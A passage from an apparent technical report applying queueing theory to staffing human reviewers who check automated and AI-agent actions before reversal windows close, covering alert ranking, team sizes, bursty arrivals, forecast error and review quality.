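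Uetz and colleagues used part of the same collection of alerts, and their results help explain why counting performed best. They scored each ranking by the chance that it places a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0.5, and a fully reversed one 0. The table compares alerts from two detectors that monitored the same simulated attack.

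| Ranking rule | Alerts from individual computers | Alerts from network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Severity label | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Many alerts within a minute | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Rare type of alert | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Weighted combination of five rules | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The attack set off thousands of alerts on individual computers, where counting worked and rarity was almost exactly wrong. It set off only 44 alerts on the network, where rarity was nearly perfect. An operator who tested the rarity rule on network traffic and then used it everywhere would have hidden most of the attack. Combining counting and rarity was more reliable, averaging 0.92 over eight datasets.

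That average relies partly on information that arrives too late for review against a short deadline. The best version scored each alert partly by what happened in the following half-hour, which is three times the usable window in the running example. When the rules could use only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75.

A more complex ranking sometimes beats counting alerts. In *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) tested the ranking in Microsoft's security product on the queues of 1,000 organisations. Experts who could not see the rankings chose the incidents that most needed attention. The product's top ten matched 92.8% of the experts' choices, compared with 52.1% for ranking by severity, 46.7% for counting alerts and 13.7% for order of arrival. The test measured agreement with expert opinion rather than with confirmed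 attacks. Microsoft's security researchers had also set some of the ranking's weights by hand, and without those weights the match was 79.3%.

Rankings can also fail when the detectors behind them get worse. In *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), the ranking quality of several methods fell to between 0.004 and 0.82 with degraded detectors, where 1 is perfect. A cautious score that allowed for uncertainty stayed at 0.996.

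Few studies test whether a ranked queue improves the reviewers' own decisions. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, gave four analysts at a telecommunications company sets of past alerts without saying how the alerts were chosen. The most important set held 149 alerts that two models had both ranked highly. Only one analyst read it, and 16 of the 22 alerts the analyst escalated (73%) were real threats, compared with 62% of those escalated from a random set read by three analysts. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), and the study had only about an 18% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

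The makeup of the sets raises another doubt. Ghifiardi and Rachman report that every alert on which the two models agreed was a real threat, but only 39.6% of the alerts in the jointly selected set given to the analyst were real threats, compared with 49.6% in the random set. By that measure, the models' joint selection was worse than random selection, even though the analyst made slightly better decisions on it.

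The analysts also disagreed widely. On the same 2,000 random alerts, one escalated 17% and another 62%, and their agreement was no better than chance. Wang and Rachev assume that a review reveals the truth, as do Lykouris and Weng. An operator who uses reviewers' decisions to test or retrain a risk score would need a second person to label part of the audit sample independently.

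## How many reviewers a target requires

Once an operator has decided which actions to review and in what order, the share reviewed in time depends on how many reviewers are on duty. In the running example without a discard rule, ten reviewers start about 36% of reviews too late, eleven about 4.5% and twelve about 0.5%. With a discard rule, the same three teams miss about 2.7%, 0.6% and 0.1% of actions, respectively.

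### The calculation

Without discards, the share of late reviews is C·exp(−(cμ − λ)D), where C is the share of actions that have to wait. A spreadsheet can find C without large factorials. Start with B = 1 for a team of zero and add one reviewer at a time, using

B(n) = R·B(n − 1)/[n + R·B(n − 1)].

B(c) is the share of arrivals that c reviewers would turn away if nothing could wait. Then

C = B(c)/[1 − ρ(1 − B(c))].

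For eleven reviewers and an offered load of 9.5, the eleven steps give B = 0.142. Utilisation is 95/110 = 0.864, so C is 0.548. Spare capacity is 15 reviews an hour, or 2.5 in the 10-minute window, so the late share is 0.548 × e^(−2.5) = 4.5%. With discards, the miss share is (1 − ρ)P/(1 − ρP) = 0.136 × 0.045/(1 − 0.864 × 0.045) = 0.64%.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Actions that wait, without discards | Late reviews, without discards | Miss share with discards |
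|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.06 | 100% | Rises to 100% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 83% | 35.9% | 2.7% |
| 11 | 0.86 | 55% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 0.79 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 0.73 | 22% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

The eleventh reviewer makes such a difference because it triples spare capacity, from 5 reviews an hour to 15. For a target of 1%, an operator needs twelve reviewers without a discard rule and eleven with one. Nine reviewers with a discard rule miss far fewer actions than ten without one.

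The table can also help set the target. With discards, the eleventh reviewer prevents about 2.0 misses an hour, the twelfth 0.5 and the thirteenth 0.09. If a reviewer costs €40 an hour, the eleventh is worth paying for when a missed action does more than about €20 of harm on average. The twelfth is worth it above €80 and the thirteenth above roughly €440. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) sets up a similar calculation that balances the cost of servers against the cost of waiting.

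### The buffer above the offered load

Any staff beyond the offered load, R, are a buffer. C can't exceed one, so the late share is at most exp(−(cμ − λ)D). To keep it below a target ε, it is enough that

(cμ − λ)D ≥ ln(1/ε), which is the same as c − R ≥ ln(1/ε)/(μD).

In the example, one person completes μD = 10/6 = 1.67 reviews during a usable window. For a target of 1%, ln(100) is 4.6, so a buffer of 4.6/1.67 = 2.8 reviewers is always enough, apart from rounding up to a whole person. At 95 actions an hour, the exact formula gives twelve reviewers, which is a buffer of 2.5.

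The arrival rate does not appear on the right-hand side. At 9,500 actions an hour, the offered load is 950, and 953 reviewers are enough to keep late reviews below 1% if arrivals are Poisson. About 88% of actions would wait, but only for 2 minutes on average. Twelve reviewers clear 20 actions in 10 minutes, while 953 clear about 1,590. The larger team can therefore tolerate a queue almost 80 times as long, while the random variation in arrivals is only ten times as large.

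A buffer of three in a team of 953 leaves almost no room for forecast error. If arrivals were 1% higher than expected, at 9,595 an hour, they would exceed the team's capacity of 9,530. Uncertainty about the arrival rate can therefore require a much larger buffer than the Poisson formula gives.

The buffer also depends strongly on the window. If the usable window were one minute instead of ten, the limit would rise to 28 extra reviewers. The exact requirement would be 17 reviewers at 95 actions an hour and 972 at 9,500, so the buffer would grow from 7.5 to 22 between those two volumes.

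### Square-root staffing

Call centres often use a different rule, square-root staffing:

c = R + β√R.

If every action could start at once, the number under review would vary around R with a standard deviation of √R. The constant β is the size of the buffer measured in those standard deviations. For large teams, the share of actions that wait is approximately

1/[1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below β. The share stays about the same as the team grows, provided β does. To make at most 20% of actions wait, β has to be about 1.06.

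The table compares that target with a limit on reviews that start after 10 minutes. Both columns use the exact M/M/c model without discards.

| Arrivals per hour | Offered load | Reviewers for at most 1% late | Reviewers for at most 20% waiting at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 9.5 | 12 | 14 |
| 950 | 95 | 98 | 106 |
| 9,500 | 950 | 953 | 984 |

The square-root rule, rounded up, gives 13, 106 and 983 reviewers, which is at most one reviewer short in each case. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues found the same accuracy across a wide range of targets, even for small loads.

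Square-root staffing suits an operator who needs most reviews to start immediately, perhaps because a wrong price loses money from the first minute. If an action does no harm until its reversal window closes, the operator can let nearly every review wait briefly and needs far fewer extra reviewers when volume is high.

A fixed limit on utilisation wastes more staff as the operation grows. At 95 actions an hour, keeping utilisation at or below 0.80 requires twelve reviewers, which also meets the 1% target. At 9,500 actions an hour, the same limit requires 1,188 reviewers, 235 more than the 1% target requires.

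### Staffing below the offered load

With discards, a large team can meet a coverage target with fewer reviewers than the offered load. If the operator accepts a 1% miss share at 9,500 actions an hour, the team doesn't have to review 95 of them, which saves 9.5 reviewers. In the M/M/c model with 10-minute windows, a team of 941 reviewers, nine fewer than the offered load, has a miss share of 0.95%.

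Zeltyn analysed large call centres under three staffing rules, allowing any distribution for how long callers wait before hanging up. *Staffing Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2009) studies how to meet service targets with as few agents as possible when callers hang up.

However, a team of 941 would start most of its reviews just before the deadline. If review times are exponentially distributed, about a third of the reviews that started in time would finish too late for a reversal, compared with a tenth for 953 reviewers without discards. An operator who staffs this tightly should allow more time for each review when setting the usable window, or base the target on reviews that finish in time.

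### Random patience and fixed windows

The usual staffing model for impatient callers is Erlang A, which adds exponentially distributed patience to the M/M/c queue. *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers* calls it the simplest model in which customers abandon the queue. In this model, a waiting caller's chance of hanging up in the next minute doesn't depend on how long they have already waited.

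With a fixed reversal window, by contrast, no action expires before minute 10, and any action still waiting at that point expires. The table compares the two kinds of window for the running example, with discards and an average window of 10 minutes in both cases.

| Reviewers | Miss share, fixed windows | Miss share, Erlang A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| 11 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
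| 14 | Below 0.01% | 1.0% |

An operator who used Erlang A for fixed windows would hire 14 reviewers to meet a 1% target when 11 would be enough. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the operator planned for fixed windows and they turned out to be exponential, 11 reviewers would miss 5.5% of actions instead of the planned 0.6%.

Both models assume that an action's window is independent of its review time. Yu and Perry (2020), in *Many-Server Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queueing Systems with Perfectly Correlated Service and Patience*, studied the extreme case in which the two are exactly proportional. This might roughly describe agents that make both small edits, which are quick to check but soon overwritten, and large migrations, which take longer to check and stay reversible for longer. The actions still in the queue after a long wait are then the ones that need long reviews. If the average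 window is 10 minutes and the average review takes 6, an action that has waited 5 minutes needs 9 minutes of review on average.

In that case, discards relieve the queue much less, because the actions that leave would have needed the least review time. Yu and Perry proved that a large team with square-root staffing then behaves almost as if no actions were discarded. They consider perfect correlation unlikely in practice but expect the weaker effect of discards to hold more generally. An operator can check for the problem by comparing the recorded review times of actions that waited with those of actions reviewed immediately.

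### Pooling and specialist queues

Each queue needs its own buffer of up to 2.8 reviewers, so dividing the work among separate queues increases the total buffer. In the next table, 95 actions an hour are split evenly among the queues, at most 1% of reviews in each queue may start late, and nothing is discarded.

| Separate queues | Actions per hour in each | Reviewers in each | Total reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
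| 1 | 95 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 19 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 3 | 30 |

With discards, a single queue needs eleven reviewers, but the other rows do not change. Small teams also lose more to rounding.

Specialists can make up for part of this if they work faster. Suppose specialisation cuts the average review from 6 minutes to 5, which also lengthens the usable window from 10 minutes to 11. Twelve specialists in two equal groups would then start 0.3% of reviews late, compared with 0.5% for twelve generalists. If specialists were no faster, 6.2% of their reviews would start late. An operator might still prefer them for their accuracy, which is not in the model.

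### Gaps between shifts

No number of reviewers helps while nobody is working. Suppose actions arrive evenly around the clock and people review them for eight hours a day. An action that arrives during the 16-hour gap can still get a timely review only if its window is open when the shift starts, so it must arrive in the last D hours of the gap. The other 16 − D hours of arrivals are lost, and even unlimited staff miss

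(16 − D)/24

of all actions, for any usable window D shorter than 16 hours. With a 10-minute window, that is 66%. An 8-hour window would halve it to 33%.

Short gaps in review also matter when reversal windows are short. Altner (2016) models a security centre with three 8-hour shifts that do not overlap. If nobody reviewed anything for 20 minutes at each of the three shift changes, every action that arrived in the first half of a gap would go unreviewed past a 10-minute deadline. Those actions would make up 2.1% of the day's total, about twice what a 1% target allows. Staggering the changes, so that only a few reviewers hand over at a time, avoids the gap.

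Keeping 12 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 2,016 hours of work a week, or about 50 full-time jobs of 40 hours, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Each extra reviewer on duty adds 4.2 jobs. Altner's model includes on-call staff as another way to deal with unpredictable workloads.

### When the load varies over the day

A manageable average arrival rate can include hours of overload. Suppose 130 actions an hour arrive for half the day and 60 an hour for the other half, an average of 95. With discards, eleven reviewers working all day would miss 15.6% of actions in the busy half and almost none in the quiet half, or 10.7% overall. Moving three reviewers from the quiet half to the busy half, for 14 in the busy half and 8 in the quiet half, would reduce the overall share missed to 0.9% with the same total hours.

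The simplest way to plan this is to treat each hour as if its arrival rate had always applied. It works well when reviews are short and the rate changes slowly. With long reviews, the workload lags behind arrivals, because people are still busy with actions that came in earlier. van Leeuwaarden and colleagues describe a method that calculates the offered load at time t from past arrivals:

R(t) = ∫ λ(t − u)·e^(−μu) du, over all u from zero upwards.

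The term e^(−μu) is the chance that a review begun u hours ago is still under way. The planner puts R(t) into the square-root rule to get a staffing level for each time of day. In a simulation where arrivals rose and fell in a regular wave, the share of customers who had to wait drifted from its target under the simple method. With the method based on R(t), the share stayed close to the target, apart from small jumps caused by rounding to whole servers.

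When arrivals follow a daily wave and reviews take 6 minutes, the workload peaks only 6 minutes after arrivals do, so the ten reviewers could use the simple method. When investigations take two hours on average, the workload peaks about 1 hour 50 minutes after arrivals do, and a rota that followed arrivals would have too few people on duty then.

### Facebook's simulator

Formulas become hard to use when many queues share reviewers. Facebook's *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that the company used to plan human review of posts. It gives an example with three queues and reviewers in Texas, India and the Philippines. The Texas reviewers handled one queue, and the proposal was to give them a second.

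| | Reviewer hours | Hours of work | Utilisation | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

The amount of work rose by only 3%, but idle time fell from 59 hours to 7, and average turnaround (the time from a post entering the queue to the decision) rose sevenfold, from about 3 minutes to 22. The M/M/c model predicts a similar effect, since the average wait in a busy queue is roughly inversely proportional to spare capacity, which fell by a factor of about 8 (59/7).

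Makhijani and colleagues argue that standard queueing results could not give them precise estimates. Their example is the theory behind cμ-type ranking rules, which assumes that arrival and service rates stay constant and that capacity roughly matches demand, neither of which was true at Facebook. The theory also assumes that the cost of delay is known when a job arrives and grows smoothly and regularly. But the harm from a post depends on how many people see it, which changes unpredictably, and on its severity, which nobody knows before the review.

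The simulator replays past jobs one by one, with their recorded review times, and follows them as they move between queues or reopen. It uses reviewers' actual log-in times and skills. Planners can add jobs, remove reviewers or reassign queues and compare the results. Facebook preferred simulation to a live trial because reviewers work on several queues, so a change to one affects the others, and because the company could not easily undo a hiring decision.

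Simulation also showed that the best way to share reviewers among queues depends on the number of reviewers. Always serving the most important group of queues first produced the most valuable reviews when there were few reviewers, but reserving a percentage of their time for each group did better when there were more.

The replay's estimates of capacity and review time may be inaccurate. Scheduled hours overstate capacity because reviewers are inactive for part of the day, so Facebook had to estimate productive time from signs such as mouse and keyboard activity. Past review times may also poorly predict those in a much busier queue, where reviewers might speed up or tire. The published charts use simulated data with disguised scales, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size.

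### Reserve time in security operations centres

Security teams face the same staffing problem with alerts about possible attacks. They can plan for analysts to spend only part of their time on the queue. In *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs using Reinforcement Learning*, Shah, Ganesan and colleagues model three centres whose analysts spend 80% of their time investigating alerts and 20% on training, writing reports and updating the rules that generate alerts. In a surge, a centre postpones this other work and asks managers to help before it sends alerts elsewhere.

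At the smallest centre, ten analysts each take 15 seconds per alert. At 80% effort they can investigate 1,920 alerts an hour, and about 1,915 arrive. One event in the study, a 30% surge lasting eight hours, would add roughly 4,600 alerts to the backlog if analysts stayed at 80% effort. If they gave all their time to alerts, the backlog would grow by about 700.

The reserve matters even more after the surge. At 80% effort, the analysts shorten the queue by about five alerts an hour, so clearing 700 would take nearly six days. At full effort it would take an hour and a half, or less if managers also reviewed alerts.

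If the reserve runs out, the centres can share their work. Shah and colleagues simulated 14-day periods with an average of seven disruptions and compared several ways of moving alerts between centres. Under one set of rules, based on what centre managers said they did, a centre asked for help only after its delays crossed a threshold. The centres then passed work back and forth, and all three ended up with severe delays. A program trained by reinforcement learning, which improves its decisions by trial and error, moved smaller batches more often and kept delays more even. Delays still grew, because the disruptions produced more alerts than the three centres together could handle.

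The inputs came from earlier research and conversations with operators, and the disruptions were simulated. That is common in this field. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from production systems or real operations centres. The simulated centres also aimed to keep the average delay within limits of two to four hours, so the simulation results do not show how many alerts missed a deadline.

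Reserve time helps with short reversal windows only if reviewers can return to the queue quickly. Twelve reviewers who spend 20% of their time on other work can complete 96 reviews an hour, fewer than ten full-time reviewers can in the running example. If they can put that work aside within a minute or two, they cover the queue almost as well as twelve full-time reviewers. If it takes an hour to call them back, six 10-minute windows will have closed by the time they return.

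Outside help has the same limitation. *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2020) proposes hiring analysts on demand for up to 12 hours at a time. Its method finds a plan in under a second on average, and the plan's cost is within 1% of the cost found by a slower exact method. But the method collects the previous hour's alerts before assigning them. With a 10-minute usable window, five in six actions would pass their deadline before assignment began.

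## How bursts of actions change the results

The calculations so far assume Poisson arrivals, but automated actions often cluster. If the same 95 actions an hour arrived in random groups averaging five, the ten reviewers would miss 16% of them with a discard rule, compared with 2.7% under Poisson arrivals.

### Why automated actions cluster

Many agents may respond to one event, such as a price change or a server failure. A faulty rule can repeat the same mistake until someone stops it. One action can also trigger others, as when one agent's edit sets off another agent's checks.

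In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) measured bursts of activity on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The agents regularly fetch shared instructions from the platform, and changes to those instructions shifted activity across the network at once. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day in early February. About a week later, agents created 148,897 posts in a day, while comments fell below 10,000. Agents also triggered activity in each other. Of the posts that received comments, 52% got their first within a minute.

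Among the 100 most active agents, 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second, and a statistical test rejected a Poisson process. The test pooled agents with different average rates, which would produce uneven gaps even if each agent acted at random. But pooling can't explain the gaps for the busiest agent, which took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. If it had spread them randomly over a single day, the median would have been about one second.

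Requests to language models also arrive in bursts. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests to a commercial platform. The busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% of requests in the steadiest group of models and up to 18% in others. In a Poisson stream at the platform's average rate, those seconds would carry about 6%, though the share would be higher by chance for a less popular group. *SMetric* (2026) reports that in coding-agent traffic from May 2026, agents sent most requests themselves, often within seconds of the last reply.

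Other evidence suggests that agent activity may be less bursty. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied 11.7 million requests on a platform for general-purpose agents. Tasks that agents started were spread more evenly over the day than tasks that people started. Where a workflow split into branches, only 0.2% of the paired requests ran at the same time. Activity that is even over the day can still include short bursts, for example if scheduled jobs all start on the hour.

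Few of the GitHub Copilot agent sessions in *AgentLogs* (2026) began with an automatic event. Failed workflow runs triggered 1.9% of sessions and alerts triggered 0.3%. The dataset also contains a two-week spike of 35,080 sessions, probably caused by a temporary change in what GitHub recorded, so an operator should check whether an apparent surge is real.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) covers a setting closer to a human review queue. A pull request is a proposed code change that waits for someone to accept it. Of 33,596 requests from coding agents, 79% were open at the same time as another agent request in the same project, and nearly all overlapping pairs came from the same agent. Some of this overlap occurs because requests stay open for a long time, not because they arrive close together. None of these studies measured arrivals at a queue where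 people check completed actions, so an operator has to measure its own arrivals.

### A four-hour surge

Suppose arrivals rise to 125 an hour for four hours and then return to 95. The surge brings 500 actions and the team can review 400 in that time, so it exceeds capacity by only 100. In the fluid model, which leaves out random fluctuations, the effects without discards are as follows:

1. As in the longer overload, actions that arrive after the first 40 minutes wait too long. The backlog has reached 16.7 by then.
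2. The surge lasts another 3 hours 20 minutes. In that time 417 actions arrive, and all their reviews start late.
3. The backlog peaks at 100 and then shrinks by only 5 an hour. It takes 16 hours 40 minutes to fall back to 16.7. Another 1,583 actions arrive in that time, and their reviews also start late.
4. In total, 2,000 reviews start late, for actions that arrive over a period of 20 hours.

With discards, the first 40 minutes are the same. After that, 25 out of every 125 actions expire, so the team misses 25 × 3⅓, or about 83 actions. Once the surge ends, no more actions expire, and the queue clears in 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 20 hours.

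The queue can hold the other 17 of the 100 excess actions without making any reviews late, because the team can review 17 actions within one usable window. Without discards, each excess action beyond those 17 makes 24 reviews late, 5 during the surge and 19 during the recovery. If normal arrivals were 80 an hour instead of 95, the team would recover faster, and the same surge would make 750 reviews late instead of 2,000.

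For comparison, random fluctuations over 20 hours without a surge make about 680 reviews late when there are no discards, and cause about 50 actions to expire when there are.

### The index of dispersion

The usual measure of burstiness is the index of dispersion for counts. If N(t) is the number of arrivals in a period of length t, then

I(t) = variance of N(t) / mean of N(t).

For Poisson arrivals, the index of dispersion is 1 over a period of any length. *A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion* (2020) uses the index over periods of all lengths rather than a single number, because arrivals can be bursty over periods of one length and regular over periods of another.

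Suppose a scheduler releases exactly eight actions every five minutes. The index is 6.4 over one minute, because a minute contains either eight actions or none, and zero over five minutes, because every five-minute period contains exactly eight. When the rate changes from day to day instead, the index is higher over longer periods. If 65 actions an hour arrive on quiet days and 125 on busy ones, the index is 1.2 over a minute and 10.5 over an hour.

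### Kingman's approximation

Kingman's approximation extends the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to arrivals that aren't Poisson. For one reviewer, with average review time s, the average wait is roughly

W ≈ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × s × (a + v)/2.

As before, v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean, and a is the same ratio for the gaps between arrivals. Poisson arrivals have a = 1. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the formula for human review of AI-generated work and note that it becomes exact as utilisation approaches one. Burstier arrivals lengthen waits but don't change the capacity needed to keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

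For ten reviewers, a common approximation multiplies the M/M/c wait by (a + v)/2, where a and v are the squared coefficients of variation of the gaps between arrivals and of the review times. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) simulates agent jobs with a = 2.25. If actions arrived one at a time with gaps this variable, the average wait without discards would rise from 9.9 minutes to 16.

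But each of those simulated jobs sends six requests. If each request led to an action that needed review, the index of dispersion over long periods would be 6 × 2.25, or 13.5. Substituting 13.5 for *a* gives an average wait of 72 minutes. An operator who measured only the gaps between jobs would miss most of the burstiness.

Measuring the gaps between individual actions can also mislead. In the example with quiet and busy days, a is only 1.22 because the gaps within each day look random. Kingman's approximation then gives an average wait of 11 minutes, but without discards the backlog would grow to 600 actions over a 24-hour busy day. The approximation fails here because it requires each gap to be independent of the last, and on a busy day short gaps follow one another for hours.

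Robust queueing deals with this by using the index over every period. *Robust Queueing for Single-Server Queues with Abandonment* (2026) explains the basic method, which looks back over a period t and subtracts the spare capacity in that period from an unusually large amount of incoming work. The estimated backlog is the largest result for any t. If the ten reviewers are treated as one fast reviewer with Poisson arrivals, this gives

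backlog ≈ the maximum over t of b√(190t) − 5t,

where t is in hours and b sets how unusual the variation is. The figure 190 combines equal contributions from arrivals and review times. With b = √2, which reproduces the Pollaczek–Khinchine average, the maximum comes at t = 3.8 hours. At 80 arrivals an hour it would come at 12 minutes. A team with little spare capacity is therefore sensitive to variation over several hours, while one with more spare time recovers before such variation can build up.

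### Batches, changing rates and chain reactions

In a batch model, each event releases several actions at once. Suppose the events form a Poisson process and the batches average m actions, with the same chance of one more action after each. The share of actions that wait longer than t without discards is then

P(W > t) = C·exp(−(cμ − λ)t/m).

This is the earlier formula with spare capacity divided by the average batch size. C, the share of actions that wait at all, also rises, from 83% with single arrivals to 94% with batches averaging five. The average wait rises from 9.9 to 56 minutes. The earlier formula for the miss share with discards still holds, because its argument doesn't depend on how arrivals are grouped.

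In a Markov-modulated model, the arrival rate switches at random between levels, such as 65 and 125 actions an hour. If each level lasts a day or more, the share of actions missed is close to an average over the two levels. When the team discards expired actions, about 25 an hour expire at the higher level and almost none at the lower. One hour at each level brings 190 actions in total, so the team misses about 13%.

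A Hawkes process models chain reactions. *Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes* (2017) describes a version in which each arrival raises the arrival rate by α, and the increase then fades at rate β. *Infinite-server queues with Hawkes input* (2017) gives an equivalent description in which some actions occur independently and any action can trigger others. Each action directly triggers n = α/β others on average, so a cluster, meaning an independent action and all the actions that follow from it, contains 1/(1 − n) actions on average. The index of dispersion over long periods is 1/(1 − n)².

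| Arrivals, all averaging 95 an hour | Index over one minute | Index over one hour | Miss share with discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| Batches averaging 2 | 3 | 3 | 6.6% |
| Batches averaging 5 | 9 | 9 | 16% |
| Hawkes, n = 2/3, follow-on actions within seconds | About 9 | 9 | About 15% |
| 65 an hour on quiet days, 125 on busy days | 1.2 | 10.5 | About 13% |

Utilisation is 0.95 in every row, so an operator who knew only the average load couldn't tell these cases apart.

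With Hawkes arrivals, a small increase in triggering can also overload the team. At n = 2/3, about 32 of the 95 hourly actions occur independently and the rest are triggered by earlier actions. If n rose to 0.70, the same 32 would lead to about 106 actions an hour, more than the team can review. If each action triggered one other on average, the queue would have no steady state at any team size.

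Batches also raise staffing needs. With batches averaging five, a 1% target requires 20 reviewers instead of 12 without discards, and 18 instead of 11 with discards. *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2023) cites a general result that, for large batches, the buffer should grow in proportion to batch size.

### Which bursts the team can absorb

If the queue starts empty, the ten reviewers can absorb about 17 more actions than they can review during the burst. A burst can therefore last 40 minutes at 125 arrivals an hour, 10 minutes at 200, or 100 seconds at 700. On an ordinary day with discards, about five actions are already waiting, so there is room for about 11 more.

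Bursts much shorter than the usable window do little harm if quieter minutes reliably follow. For example, when the scheduler releases eight actions every five minutes, the team reviews each group in about 4.8 minutes, just before the next one arrives. Randomly timed batches are just as brief, but several can come close together by chance, so the number of arrivals also varies over longer periods.

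Long bursts temporarily overload the team. Suppose arrivals alternate between 125 and 65 actions an hour, with equal time at each rate. In the fluid model with discards, the team misses nothing if each period lasts 40 minutes or less. It misses 4% of all actions with one-hour periods, 11% with four-hour periods and 13% with 24-hour periods.

Some long bursts are predictable. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 18% of their daytime level. *Vesta* (2026) notes that the number of active agent sessions often follows users' working hours. A rota can allow for this daily pattern, but not for an unexpected surge.

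### When the arrival rate is a forecast

A buffer of about three reviewers meets a 1% target at any volume if the arrival rate is known. But operators have to forecast the rate, and covering the same percentage error takes more reviewers as volume grows.

If forecasting errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, the team must be able to handle 16% more arrivals than forecast to meet the 1% target on 95% of days. The table uses the M/M/c model without discards.

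| Forecast arrivals per hour | Reviewers if the forecast is exact | Reviewers with 10% forecasting error | Buffer above the forecast load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 12 | 14 | 4.5 |
| 950 | 98 | 114 | 19 |
| 9,500 | 953 | 1,109 | 159 |

The two largest operations each need a buffer of roughly a sixth to a fifth of the forecast load, so the economies of scale seen with Poisson arrivals have largely disappeared.

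*Scaling limits for infinite-server systems in a random environment* (2016) explains that when the arrival rate is itself random, the number of jobs in service has the usual Poisson variance plus a term proportional to the variance of the rate. If the error stays at 10% of the forecast, the Poisson variance grows in proportion to volume and the added term grows with the square of volume. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues therefore replace √R with √(R + σ²) in the square-root staffing rule, which sets how many staff to add above the offered load R. Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in the forecast load. A 10% error enlarges this buffer of added staff by only 5% at an offered load of 9.5, but more than triples it at 950.

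A large team that staffs for an exact forecast can do worse than a small one. Suppose arrivals are 10% higher than expected and both teams use discards. A team of 11 reviewers that expected 95 actions an hour misses 2.4% of actions. A team of 953 that expected 9,500 an hour misses at least 8.8%, because it had planned to run at over 99% utilisation.

The large operation can at least detect the error sooner. At 9,500 actions an hour, a 10% rise adds about 158 arrivals in ten minutes, four times the usual random variation. At 95 an hour, the same rise would take nearly 17 hours to stand out as clearly. If extra reviewers are available at short notice, the large operation can therefore keep a smaller buffer than the one in the table.

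### When the mistakes arrive in the burst

Coverage counts every action equally, but if a faulty rule causes a burst, most of the harmful actions arrive when the team is least able to check them. The table compares two such bursts over 24 hours, with discards, oldest-first review and 95 ordinary actions an hour. It uses the fluid model and assumes that the ordinary actions are harmless.

| | Four-hour surge | Ten-minute burst |
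|---|---|---|
| Extra actions, all wrong | 120 | 100 |
| Actions missed, right or wrong | 83 | 83 |
| Coverage over 24 hours | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Wrong actions reviewed in time | 83% | 29% |

Both days have the same coverage, but in the ten-minute burst about 71 of the 100 wrong actions pass their reversal deadline before review. An operator can detect the difference by calculating coverage for each hour, or each ten minutes, and weighting it by the harm found. A monthly average would hide the difference even more.

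Bursts may be riskier even without a faulty rule. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that busy periods often bring harder cases, giving end-of-quarter reporting and urgent legal review as examples. They don't measure how strong the link is, and their model treats the arrival rate and the mix of risks as separate inputs.

Repeated errors can also be easier to fix than scattered ones. In the ten-minute burst, a reviewer could open the first wrong action almost immediately and finish checking it after about six minutes. If the reviewer recognised the pattern, the operator could stop the rule and undo all the wrong actions together, including those nobody had reviewed. With a 20-minute reversal window, about 14 minutes would remain to undo the earliest one.

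Reversing a burst of actions produced by one rule requires a way to find them all and reverse them as a group. This is harder when the actions affect one another. When Xu and colleagues tried to combine pairs of code changes that the same agent had open at once, 20% of the pairs conflicted. They tested merging, not undoing, but the conflicts suggest that actions from one burst often alter the same files, so reversing one could disturb another.

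## How workload changes reviewers' speed and care

The calculations so far assume that reviewers work at the same speed and with the same care however long the queue is. But people may hurry when the queue is long, tire after hours of work, or decide that some actions don't need careful review. Hurrying can raise the share of actions reviewed in time while lowering the number of mistakes reviewers catch.

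### Effective coverage

Effective coverage is coverage multiplied by the chance that a review catches a fault when there is one. If a team starts 90% of its reviews in time and those reviews catch 70% of the faults present, effective coverage is 63%.

Suppose a six-minute review catches 80% of faults, and reviewers find the same proportion of the remaining faults in each minute of checking. A five-minute review then catches 74%. The table applies this to the ten reviewers, using the M/M/c model with discards. Shorter reviews also leave more of the 20-minute reversal window for waiting, so the usable window grows from 10 minutes in the top row to 13 in the bottom row.

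| Average review | Faults caught per review | Coverage, 95 an hour | Effective coverage, 95 an hour | Coverage, 125 an hour | Effective coverage, 125 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
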